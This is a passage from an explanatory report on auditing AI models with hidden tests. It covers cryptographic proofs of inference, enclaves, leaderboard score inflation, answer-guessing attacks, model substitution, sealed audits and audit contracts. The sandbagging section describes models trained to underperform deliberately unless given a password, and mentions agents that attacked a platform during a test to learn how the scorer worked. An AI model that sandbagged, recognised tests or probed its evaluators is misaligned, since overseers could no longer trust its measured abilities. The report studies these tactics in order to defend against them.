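TRUCE also deals with a benchmark owner that shows auditors good questions and then uses bad ones in the test. As in the spot check on a hospital's fingerprinted records, the owner commits to every question before the auditor picks a sample, and the test has to use the same commitments. An enclave can check the questions against the commitments, but with multi-party computation the owner also needs a zero-knowledge proof.

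### Proving that a language model gave an answer

Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs were far too slow for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) mentions a system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. It also repeats an estimate that another system, zkLLM, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. That estimate assumed a separate 803-second proof for each token. But once an answer exists, one proof can cover all of it, and the figures in *Sable* (2026) imply that zkLLM's 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models.

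Nine months later, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model wrote a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell whether a routing service or an attacker has substituted another model. Auditors who test through an API have the same problem.

The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

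- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes. The commitment is then good for about 16 million requests.
- One H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.
- Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

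*Sable* offers a way to compare systems by dividing the proving time by the number of weights and tokens. On that measure, FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. The Sable system is about as fast as FlashProve on ordinary models, but its proofs don't yet hide the weights, so it suits only models that anyone can download.

A 72-fold overhead is affordable for an audit, though it would be very expensive for a company that wanted to prove every reply it sent to customers. After the 39-minute commitment, proving a test of 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU, and checking the proofs would take just under five hours.

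The method has faster variants, but they offer less protection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the provider commits to every intermediate number in a calculation and then reveals only a random path through it. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But each check reveals some of the weights, which a company with a secret model may not accept.

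*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the more basic objection that FlashProve doesn't prove anything about the model customers use. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so FlashProve proves the behaviour of a whole-number copy of the model. Commercial servers use floating-point numbers, which they round at every step. The copy and the original can give different answers to long prompts, or whenever two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. An auditor could require the company to run the test on the copy, but the certificate would then cover only an approximation of the product.

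Song's alternative commits to the real weights and checks a random sample of the calculations, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. This is good enough to catch a company that saves money by secretly serving a smaller model, but not for a safety audit, where changing a few words can turn a harmful reply into a refusal. Lowering that share to 10% means the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work to produce. The system is also at an early stage, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

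Software errors are another risk. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol sound in the proof assistant Lean, but Pogorelec reports that they don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the running code match. A mistake in the checking program could let a false proof through, and one in the proving program could leak weights.

### Comparison with enclaves

Enclaves still add much less overhead than cryptographic proofs. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 3% or less when a model answered prompts in an enclave with adapted software, compared with 72 to 94 times for FlashProve.

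Unlike an enclave, FlashProve also doesn't hide the questions from the model's owner. Methods that hide them without special hardware are even slower. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites reports that generative models take hundreds of seconds per token under cryptographic protection. That paper argues for a system based on enclaves, though, and TRUCE's 12 seconds for a 100-token passage shows that the process can be much faster. But if generating each token took 12 seconds, a 500-token answer would still take more than an hour and a half.

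Enclaves have the disadvantage of tying the audit to particular chips. Song points out that NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't help with models that run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### When a valid proof gives a misleading certificate

A zero-knowledge proof can be perfectly correct and still mislead the auditor. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied what they call cryptographic model certification, which typically works like this:

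1. The auditor chooses the audit data and shows them to the model owner.
2. The owner commits to its model.
3. The owner proves that the committed model meets the required standard on the audit data, for example 95% accuracy.
4. The auditor certifies the committed model.
5. When a customer uses the model, the owner proves that the answer came from the certified version.

The order of the first two steps is a problem because an owner that sees the audit data before committing to a model can build one that does well on those cases and behaves differently on others. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source. An insurer could use this method to get a certificate of accuracy for a model that wrongly rejects most claims.

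A model owner that knows only part of the audit data can still cheat the audit. Requiring the owner to prove that it trained the model correctly doesn't prevent this, because the owner also chose the training data. Standard statistical tests did not reliably detect that anything was wrong with that data.

Luck and colleagues mainly used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and their results for neural networks are preliminary. However, the weakness comes from the procedure, not the type of model. They examined nine published certification methods and found six at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in these methods was sound, and the vulnerabilities often arose because the designers had not specified when the owner gets to see the data.

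Their remedy is to swap the first two steps, so that the owner commits to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample. They also calculate how large the sample should be. If the auditor tests *n* cases and allows a margin of δ, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

2e<sup>−2*n*δ<sup>2</sup></sup>

Suppose the model is allowed to be wrong in at most 5% of cases. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the auditor passes any model with a measured error of up to 7%. By the formula, the chance of failing a model that meets the 5% standard is below one in 1,000, and so is the chance of passing one whose true error is above 9%. Halving the margin takes 40,000 cases.

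Few hospitals have that many. With 200 cases, the margin for the same confidence is about 14 points, so a pass would guarantee only that the error is below 33%. The formula is cautious. An exact calculation would give a somewhat better guarantee, but still not a precise one.

The remedy also uses up test data. The owner has to see the test cases to produce the proof, so the auditor needs new ones for the next audit. An auditor with a small, expensive set of secret test cases would do better to use an enclave, which keeps them secret so they can be used again.

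### Letting the model owner do most of the work

Judging the replies is sometimes the most expensive part of an audit, for instance when experts have to read each one. An auditor working alone has to judge roughly 1/*g*<sup>2</sup> replies to measure a rate to within a precision *g*. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that with the owner's help the auditor needs to judge only about 1/*g*. The owner judges the full 1/*g*<sup>2</sup>, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the owner.

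The simplest version is a spot check. Suppose a company claims that 4% of its model's replies are harmful, but the true rate is 8%.

1. The auditor chooses 2,400 prompts at random.
2. The company runs the model on all of them and sends back a list that marks each reply as harmful or harmless.
3. The auditor checks that the share marked harmful is within one percentage point of the claimed 4%.
4. The auditor picks 150 prompts from the list at random, runs the model on them and judges the replies itself.

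Even allowing for chance, about 7% of the 2,400 replies will be harmful. To get the harmful share on its list down to 5%, the company has to mark at least 48 of the replies, or 2%, falsely. Each of the auditor's checks has a 2% chance of finding a false mark, and the chance that all 150 checks miss is 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5%. The auditor will therefore probably catch the company by judging 150 replies instead of 2,400.

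The auditor needs fewer replies to check the result than the company needs to measure it, because a single false entry is enough to expose the company. Doubling the precision would require the company to judge four times as many replies, but the auditor only twice as many.

The company must not know which replies the auditor will check until it has sent the list. It must also fix the model before it sees the prompts. Otherwise it could tailor the model to the prompts, or produce the list with one model and answer the auditor's checks with another. Couteau and colleagues assume that the model is fixed. In practice, the company would have to publish a commitment to the model and prove that its replies came from that model, perhaps with a system like FlashProve.

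Honest people also disagree about what is harmful. Couteau and colleagues have a version of the method that allows for this, but it can only check a claim to within a margin larger than twice the rate of disagreement. If the company's experts and the auditor's disagree about 3% of replies, that margin must be more than 6 percentage points.

The method doesn't reduce the amount of real-world data the auditor has to collect. Couteau and colleagues prove that, except for rates very close to 0% or 100%, the auditor still needs about 1/*g*<sup>2</sup> real cases, even if it judges only a few of them. Using artificial cases can avoid this data collection. The parties agree on a program that generates them, the company fixes its model, and a public lottery draw then determines which cases the program produces. The company judges them all once, and any number of auditors can check the result.

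The certificate then applies to artificial cases, which may not resemble real ones. If the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between the two populations, an overall rate can be wrong by up to one point. For a group that makes up 10% of the artificial cases, the guaranteed limit on the error is 22 points.

None of this hides anything, because the company sees the prompts and the auditor has to be able to run the model and read its replies.

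### Publishing only the hashes of the answers

Protecting only the answers takes much less computation. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes publishing a benchmark's questions but replacing each correct answer with its hash. Anyone can then test a model by hashing its answer and comparing the two hashes. The test needs no enclave or custodian, and the answers can't leak into training data because nobody has published them.

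Hashed answers are vulnerable to guessing. If a question has four possible answers, anyone can hash all four and see which one matches. A four-digit number has only 10,000 possibilities, so trying them all would take less than three hours even with a deliberately slow hash that takes one second.

Long answers are harder to guess but also harder to match, because a different spelling or an extra word produces a completely different hash. The method therefore works only for answers that have one exact form and are still difficult to guess, such as the name of an obscure chemical. For hazardous subjects, a published hash can also help people who should not have the answer, because they can use it to check their guesses. *Hashmarks* acknowledges that the method strikes "an imperfect balance" between testing knowledge and giving it away.

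The questions remain public too, so a developer can write its own answers to them and train its model on those.

### Which method to use now

An enclave is the only practical way to put secret questions to a large commercial model. Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption would protect the questions without special hardware, but they are too slow for models of this size.

An auditor that only wants to know whether customers are getting the model it tested doesn't need to hide its questions. In that case, a zero-knowledge proof is a realistic alternative to an enclave, at least for a sample of replies. However, FlashProve is a prototype, demonstrated on a model whose weights were already public.

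The regulator with the tumour model has more options, because medical imaging models are often small. If the hospital won't release its scans and the manufacturer won't release its weights, multi-party computation could work without an enclave, provided that both have a fast connection and the manufacturer will disclose the model's architecture. The regulator should also insist on a version that detects cheating, which will need more computation and communication than TRUCE's figures suggest.

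Auditors could also combine the two approaches by producing a zero-knowledge proof inside an enclave. The enclave would hide the questions from the model's owner, and the auditor, who knows the questions, could check the proof against the owner's published commitment. If someone broke the chip's protection, the questions and the weights might leak, but a false result would still fail the check. FlashProve already runs on the H100, which supports enclaves, but neither its developers nor the teams behind the Gemini tests have reported trying this.

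## How can a model owner cheat on a test it cannot see?

Even when an enclave or a cryptographic method hides the test questions, the model owner decides which models to submit, usually learns the scores, and controls what its customers receive afterwards. The owner can use each of these to make a model look better than it is.

### Submitting many versions and publishing the best

Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance gives each version's score a standard deviation of

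√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.26 percentage points

The highest of 27 independent scores is, on average, about two standard deviations above the true figure, so the company can expect its highest-scoring version to get about 82.5%. If it publishes only that score, it gains 2.5 points without improving the model.

In practice, the inflation would usually be smaller, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to about 1.3 points. A longer test also reduces it, to 0.8 points with 10,000 questions and independent scores.

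The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants there, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten private variants in the same period, and academic laboratories had none. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of their private variants.

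Singh and colleagues tested how much this could matter by submitting the same model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. On the site's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which made these models and competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard.

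LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. It added that any company could submit as many variants as it liked, as long as the site had capacity. The point about noise is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the highest of several scores benefits from that noise.

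Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, say, three private variants at a time. An auditor with a secret test can easily enforce these rules if nobody can run the test without its approval. It can also remove the inflation by letting the company choose its best version on one set of questions and then scoring that version once on a fresh set. In the example, the fresh score would average 80% again, but the auditor would need a second set of secret questions.

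Fresh questions don't help if the company has selected a version of its model that exploits a weakness in the scoring. If the graders prefer long, flattering replies, for example, a version that writes them will score well on new questions too.

### Learning from repeated scores

A company that may take the same test many times can use each score to improve the next one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no skill at the task. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, it could go like this:

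1. The company submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set gets about 500 right, but chance typically moves the score up or down by 13 or so.
2. A set that scored 513 agrees with the truth slightly more often than not, so the company keeps it. A set that scored 487 is just as useful once the company reverses every answer.
3. For each item, the company submits the answer that the majority of the 100 sets give.

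After the reversals, each set is right on about 51.26% of the items. On any one item, the expected number of correct votes is therefore 51.26 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right with probability

Φ(1.26/5) ≈ 0.60

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The company has reached 60% accuracy without knowing anything about the subject. Blum and Hardt's own version throws away the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them, which would give about 57%.

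With *k* scored guesses on *n* items, the attack reaches an accuracy of roughly Φ(0.8√(*k*/*n*)).

| Scored guesses | Accuracy on 1,000 items | Accuracy on 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% |
| 400 | 69% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% |

This accuracy disappears on new items. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 items, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attack raised the public score, but the combined answers were still right only about half the time on the other 8,000 items.

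Blum and Hardt were thinking of Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, where competitors can see the test questions but not the answers. A company that can't see the questions could still use the attack. Each of its 100 models would calculate a yes or no from a hash of the question and a secret number, so that model would always answer a given question the same way. The final model would repeat all 100 calculations and take the majority. An auditor could disrupt this version by rewording the questions slightly for each run.

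This attack never has to determine any single answer, unlike the prime-number attack on log-loss. A company can also do something similar without meaning to cheat. If its developers keep only the small changes that raise the score, some of those changes will have helped only by luck.

The simplest defence is to limit how many scores the model owner receives. The practice phase of the DREAM mammography challenge allowed nine submissions, and with that many the attack gains only about three points on a test of 1,000 items. Another defence is to round the scores, but Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if the rounding error is no larger than 1/√*n*, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 items.

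Their own defence, the Ladder, allows unlimited submissions but reveals a new score only for a clear improvement. The auditor sets a margin, say three points. If a submission beats the company's previous best by more than the margin, the company receives the new score, rounded to a multiple of three. Otherwise it receives the old best again. A company whose best is 81% would get 81% back for a submission that scored 83%, and couldn't tell whether it had done better or worse. A submission that scored 85% would get 84%.

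The worst-case error, meaning the gap between the displayed best score and the true accuracy of the best submission, then grows in proportion to

(log *k* / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>

instead of √(*k*/*n*). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions increases the ordinary error tenfold but the Ladder's by about a quarter at most.

For small tests, the formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees at 95% confidence only that the displayed score is within about 33 percentage points of the true score. The Ladder did much better in their simulated attack, where the error was no larger than chance would produce among random guesses. They also applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed, so it seems to have little effect on honest competitors.

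A company can weaken the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts need ten times the data. An auditor that signs a contract with each company can find out who is behind a submission more easily than a public website can.

The Ladder has another disadvantage in a safety audit. When a new version is worse than the last, the company is shown the old, better score again. This does no harm in a competition that counts only each team's best entry, but a regulator needs to know if an update has made a product less safe. The auditor could use the Ladder for feedback during development and score the released version separately on unused questions.

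### Selling a different model from the one tested

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta had tuned the leaderboard version for conversation, and it differed from the version released to users. The site, now called Arena, has rules last updated on 30 April 2026 that require a company to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until the site can retest it.

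The clearest evidence of model substitution concerns resellers, not the companies that make the models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services, used in 187 academic papers, that claimed to sell access to well-known models. They tested 24 models sold by three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint supports a claim of substitution but can't prove it.

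A smaller change is much harder to detect. Companies often save money by compressing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish the original models' replies from those of compressed versions, but the programs did no better than chance. Asking a model its name did not help either, because the compressed version gives the same name and a hidden instruction can make a model give a false one. A statistical comparison of replies worked for some large models when the provider substituted every reply. When the provider substituted only 20% of replies, the test flagged it no more often than it would have flagged an honest provider.

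A newer test does better on this kind of partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, checks 200 replies as follows:

1. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each reply is to that model.
2. Honest providers use different settings, for example for how much randomness to allow, and these shift all the replies together. The auditor estimates the shift from the whole batch and corrects for it.
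3. The auditor counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. It compares the count with those it gets by running the claimed model under many legitimate settings.

When a provider answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. Its false positive rate was at most 7% for each of the 26 honest services. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. In one experiment where the substitute was an older model from the same family, the test never detected substitution at 10% of requests and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

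The test also needs the claimed model's weights, so it works only for models that anyone can download. Replaying a conversation on a trusted copy has the same limit. *DiFR* recommends turning off random sampling and comparing some of the provider's replies with the copy's. The auditor has to allow for small numerical differences, because Cai and colleagues found that the outputs never matched exactly across 100 questions. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have the weights, hidden instructions or random numbers that a replay requires.

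For closed models, statistical tests can only compare a service with its own past, according to Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies. This is still useful to an auditor, which could record a fingerprint during the audit and check later whether the public service still matches it. Researchers have recently proposed two cheap fingerprints:

- *One Token Is Enough* (2026) asks short questions many times and compares how often the model gives each one-token answer. An audit uses at most a few hundred tokens of output.
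- *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) uses the token counts that a service reports with each reply. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. In a simulated switch between two models, the difference from the recorded counts was zero before the switch and 71 to 73 tokens after it.

A determined company could exploit weaknesses in both methods. A service could report false token counts. It could also recognise a published set of audit questions and send only those to the genuine model, which *One Token Is Enough* lists as a threat. The auditor should therefore write new questions that look like ordinary use. Token counts would also not reveal the substitution that matters most for safety, where a company submits a cautious version of its model and sells a more permissive one, because two versions of one model usually divide text in the same way.

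A company can alter a product's behaviour without changing the model's weights. Song lists several ways, including changing the hidden instructions, dropping earlier parts of a long conversation and giving the model less time to reason. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a test for reduced reasoning time. The auditor sends pairs of equally difficult problems, paying for high effort on one and low effort on the other, and passes the service only if the high-effort answers are clearly better. The test uses no fixed standard because the genuine gap between the two settings varied from 7 to 26 percentage points over four dates.

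If the company commits only to the weights, it can still change the hidden instructions and settings, so it should commit to those too. Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof could then tie each reply to the whole audited system. But Zhou and colleagues found that customers cannot on their own adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against a dishonest provider. The auditor therefore has to get the company's agreement before the audit, while the auditor can still refuse to go ahead.

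### Behaving differently during the test

A model has to read the test questions to answer them, even if its owner never sees them. The owner could therefore train the model to recognise likely test questions and answer them differently, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and changed how its cars ran. On a safety test, the model might refuse requests it would normally help with. On a test for dangerous abilities, it might give worse answers than it is capable of.

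*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an experiment that tested whether auditors could detect the second kind of sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute ran it with researchers from Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI, as a contest between a red team and a team of auditors. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. With the password, each of the two had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, to show that it still had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team could mislead the auditors by giving any of the five models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

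The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. It knew neither the passwords nor how the red team had trained the models, but it had a weaker model that it knew to be honest for comparison. The contest had two phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Main methods | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts, looking for signs of deception in the models' activations | Training the models further, on up to 16 correct examples per test |
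| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

An auditor that declared all five models honest without looking at them would have got three right.

In the first phase, the blue team accused all three honest models and missed one of the sandbaggers. Reading the transcripts didn't help, because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to copy the answers of a weaker model. The activations were more informative, correctly suggesting deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives caused false alarms.

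Further training was the most successful method. Training on a single correct example from the test was enough to bring both sandbagging models up to their full ability. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This doesn't matter for many audits, because a regulator that wants to know how capable a model is can use the score after training, whether or not the owner cheated.

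To use this method, an auditor needs permission to train a copy of the model, which ordinary API access may not include. The training examples must also come from the right test, because training on other tasks did not reliably expose the hidden ability. If the test is about making a weapon, somebody has to write a correct and therefore dangerous example.

Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities might be harder to bring out in a model that sandbags for its own reasons than in one trained to respond to a password. They tested few models, used only tasks with clear right and wrong answers, and had only one blue team. But their set-up closely resembles that of a dishonest company, since the red team trained the models specifically to fool the investigators. Models may also try to find out how a test works without anyone training them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the platform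 Hugging Face during a test. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how the scorer worked (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Auditing real use in secret

An auditor can make the test impossible to recognise instead of trying to catch a model that recognises tests. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a sealed audit, which takes its sample from the system's real use.

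Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of real cases. It recognises a share *d* of the auditor's test cases, and in those it avoids a share ε of its usual failures. An ordinary audit will then measure a failure rate of

*p*(1 − *d*ε)

If the system fails in 5% of real cases, recognises 80% of the test cases and masks 90% of its failures in those it recognises, the audit will measure a failure rate of 5% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.4%. A larger test would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

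For the tumour model, a sealed audit could work like this:

1. The auditor secretly draws 400 numbers at random between 1 and 10,000, and publishes a commitment to the list.
2. The hospitals use the model on their next 10,000 patients as usual.
3. Independent experts check the model's results for the 400 patients whose numbers are on the list.
4. The auditor reveals the list, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

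While the model runs, the choice of sampled patients is hidden from both the model and the manufacturer, so the model can do well on the sample only by doing well on everyone. The commitment also prevents the auditor from choosing the patients after seeing the results.

deVadoss calculates how much difference this makes when the rules allow at most a 5% failure rate. To be reasonably sure that a system meets the limit, an auditor that checks 400 cases should pass it only if it finds 11 failures or fewer. A system that fails in 6% of real cases, recognises every test case and masks 60% of its failures would pass an ordinary audit 74% of the time. It would pass a sealed audit 0.2% of the time. In the example with 1.4%, the system would pass an ordinary audit about 99% of the time.

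These figures come from formulas and simulations, and deVadoss did not test the method on a real AI system. In a real sealed audit, someone would have to establish the right answer for each sampled case. For a tumour model, this could mean waiting months for a diagnosis. If the model's owner controlled this step, it could mark failures as successes. The experts would also need to see real patients' records or users' conversations, so at a hospital they would probably have to be staff or inspectors with legal permission.

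The method covers only the audit period, so an owner that knows when the period starts could run a safer version of the model until it ends. Audits should therefore follow one another without gaps. The method also can't replace a test before release, and it is a poor way to look for rare dangers. If one conversation in 100,000 includes a request for help with a weapon, a random sample of 400 will almost certainly contain none.

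### Choosing favourable sites, measures and exclusions

A manufacturer that never sees the scans may still know which hospitals its AI system will do well at. It knows which scanners its training images came from, and it can find out which scanners each hospital uses. In the Swiss mammography study, leaving out the Philips machine would have raised the AI system's sensitivity from 83.8% to 90.5%.

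The manufacturer can also make the model look better by choosing which measure to report. It could report the AUC if the model ranks patients well but has a bad threshold, or the pooled sensitivity if the largest hospitals have the best results. Five measures, four thresholds and three rules for excluding patients give 60 possible headline figures.

Exclusions often sound reasonable. A manufacturer might argue that very small tumours are outside the model's intended use. At a hospital where 40% of the tumours were small, leaving them out would raise the average Dice score of the brain-tumour model HD-GLIO from 0.68 to 0.86. Leaving out cases that the software can't process has a similar effect. Suppose a system finds 90 of 100 cancers in the images it can read, but can't read the images of ten other patients with cancer. Its sensitivity is 90% if those ten patients are excluded and 82% if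 their cancers are counted as missed.

The auditor's main defence is to choose the hospitals, preferably at random from those that use or plan to use the model. Before anyone runs the test, it should publish a plan with the measures, thresholds and exclusion rules, so that a result that departs from the plan is easy to spot. If the system can't read an image, the auditor should count it as missed unless the plan says otherwise. The manufacturer can still lobby for a favourable plan. It can also sell only to hospitals where it expects the model to do well, but that is harmless as long as the certificate covers only similar hospitals.

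Sometimes only the owner knows how customers use its product, so the auditor has to ask. Suppose half of a system's real cases are easy, with a 1% failure rate, and half are hard, with a 10% failure rate. The overall rate is 5.5%, above a 5% limit. If the owner declares that 80% of cases are easy and the auditor samples in that proportion, the measured rate will be about 2.8%.

deVadoss suggests comparing the declaration with real use afterwards and charging a penalty based on the squared differences:

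penalty = λ × Σ(declared share − real share)<sup>2</sup>

λ sets the size of the penalty. For the false declaration of 80% easy and 20% hard, the sum is 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.18. If λ is ten times the value of the certificate, the penalty is 1.8 times that value, so lying leaves the owner worse off.

An owner can still gain from a small lie. An owner that declares 65% easy cases tells a lie half as large, which halves the reduction in the failure rate but cuts the penalty to a quarter. deVadoss proves that no finite penalty makes complete honesty the best policy in general, but a large one limits how much an owner can gain. In simulations with no penalty, owners whose systems were over the limit got a certificate 46% of the time. With λ at ten times the certificate's value, they got one 0.2% of the time, about as often as if they had told the truth. The penalty requires someone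 other than the owner, such as the cloud company or app store that delivers the service, to observe real use.

An honest declaration can still hide a group of people for whom the system works badly. If a system fails for 15% of a group that makes up 1% of its users, and for 2% of everyone else, its overall failure rate is 2.13%. deVadoss calculates that it would have an 85% chance of passing a 400-case audit with a 5% failure limit, although the group's failure rate is three times that limit. The audit would include about four people from the group.

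The auditor needs about 312 cases from a group to have a good chance of certifying it when the system works well for that group. Collecting them by sampling all users at random would take about 31,200 cases. Sampling the group directly takes far fewer, but then the auditor has to name the groups in advance. If either side could choose the groups after seeing the results, it could keep looking until it found one that supported its position.

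## What agreements and laws does such an audit need?

Most defences against cheating depend on an agreement made before the test. For example, an auditor can't choose the hospitals at random if the contract lets the manufacturer choose them.

### Decisions to settle in advance

When the model, the data and the machine belong to different organisations, each of them can block the others. They need to agree on at least these points:

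| Decision | What can go wrong | A sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test? | The model owner picks sites or measures that suit its model | The auditor chooses, after hearing the owner, and publishes the plan before the run |
| Who approves the code? | A party rejects code because it fears the answer | A refusal needs a stated privacy or security reason, and the auditor publishes a list of refusals |
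| Who hosts the machine and pays for it? | The host tampers with it | A host with no stake in the result, paid in advance |
| Who may stop the run? | A party stops a test that is going badly | Only for listed emergencies, with every interruption in the final report |
| Who receives the results? | The first to see them suppresses them | Everyone entitled to them receives them at the same time |
| Who may publish a bad result? | A confidentiality clause silences the auditor | The auditor, after a fixed period for corrections |
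| Who answers for a leak? | Each party blames another | The party that controlled the part that leaked, up to an agreed limit |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by AVERI, makes similar recommendations for audits of AI companies. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record should include its objections so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. An independent mediator should settle disputes about access quickly, because a long dispute can delay an audit until after the model's release. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

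Liability for leaks is harder to settle. A small non-profit auditor could not compensate a company for a stolen model, so it needs insurance or a limit on what it owes. If the audit uses an enclave, a leak may also be the fault of the chip maker, which has signed no contract with either side and promises no protection against physical attacks. The audit contract should state who bears that loss.

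The right to publish doesn't have to cover every detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), says the public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material, and developers may need detailed findings to fix problems. It advises evaluators to withhold a large part of any test set, because a developer can use released questions to generate similar ones for training.

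### Template terms and the right to withhold a score

A hospital normally needs a data use or data transfer agreement to share data. Karargyris and colleagues report that negotiating one often takes several months or more. A regulator working with 30 hospitals could face 30 such negotiations. MedPerf's developers want to replace them with one set of template terms.

The template can be short because the software already fixes most of the technical safeguards, so lawyers don't have to negotiate them. The terms cover basic promises, such as not to reverse-engineer a model or extract data from it. This should save time, but Karargyris and colleagues described the saving in 2023 as an aim and did not measure it. Each hospital must still do its own legal and ethical review, and the researchers accept that technical safeguards should not fully replace legal duties.

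MedPerf's rules protect hospitals well but create a problem for auditors, because a bad score could be withheld at two steps. A hospital can refuse to upload a score, and the benchmark committee can let the model owner decide whether to share the model's results with other participants or the public.

Withheld scores distort the result in the same way as failed runs. Suppose hospitals D and E in the earlier example withhold their low scores, perhaps because they worry the scores reflect badly on their scans or labels. The pooled sensitivity rises only from 90% to 92%, but the worst reported result rises from 65% to 90%, and the regulator would conclude that the model works about equally well everywhere.

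If the hospitals registered their datasets first, the regulator at least knows that 100 cancers are missing from the results. The model found 832 of the other 900, so its pooled sensitivity must be between 83% (if it missed all 100) and 93% (if it found them all). The report should give this range.

It would be better if the hospital could not withhold the results because it disliked the score. Before the run, its privacy officer could check a results file made from sample data, including the size of each group and the rounding. The hospital would then promise to release the real file if it has the same layout, unless a privacy problem arises that nobody foresaw.

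### Two regulators that query records they do not hold

Medicines regulators have worked in a similar way for years. In 2007, the US Congress told the FDA to build a system for monitoring the safety of approved drugs, with data on 25 million people by 2010 and 100 million by 2012. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009 and became a full system in 2016. It has passed the 100 million target.

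Sentinel's records are mostly insurance claims, and they stay with the insurers and health systems that hold them. A query works as follows:

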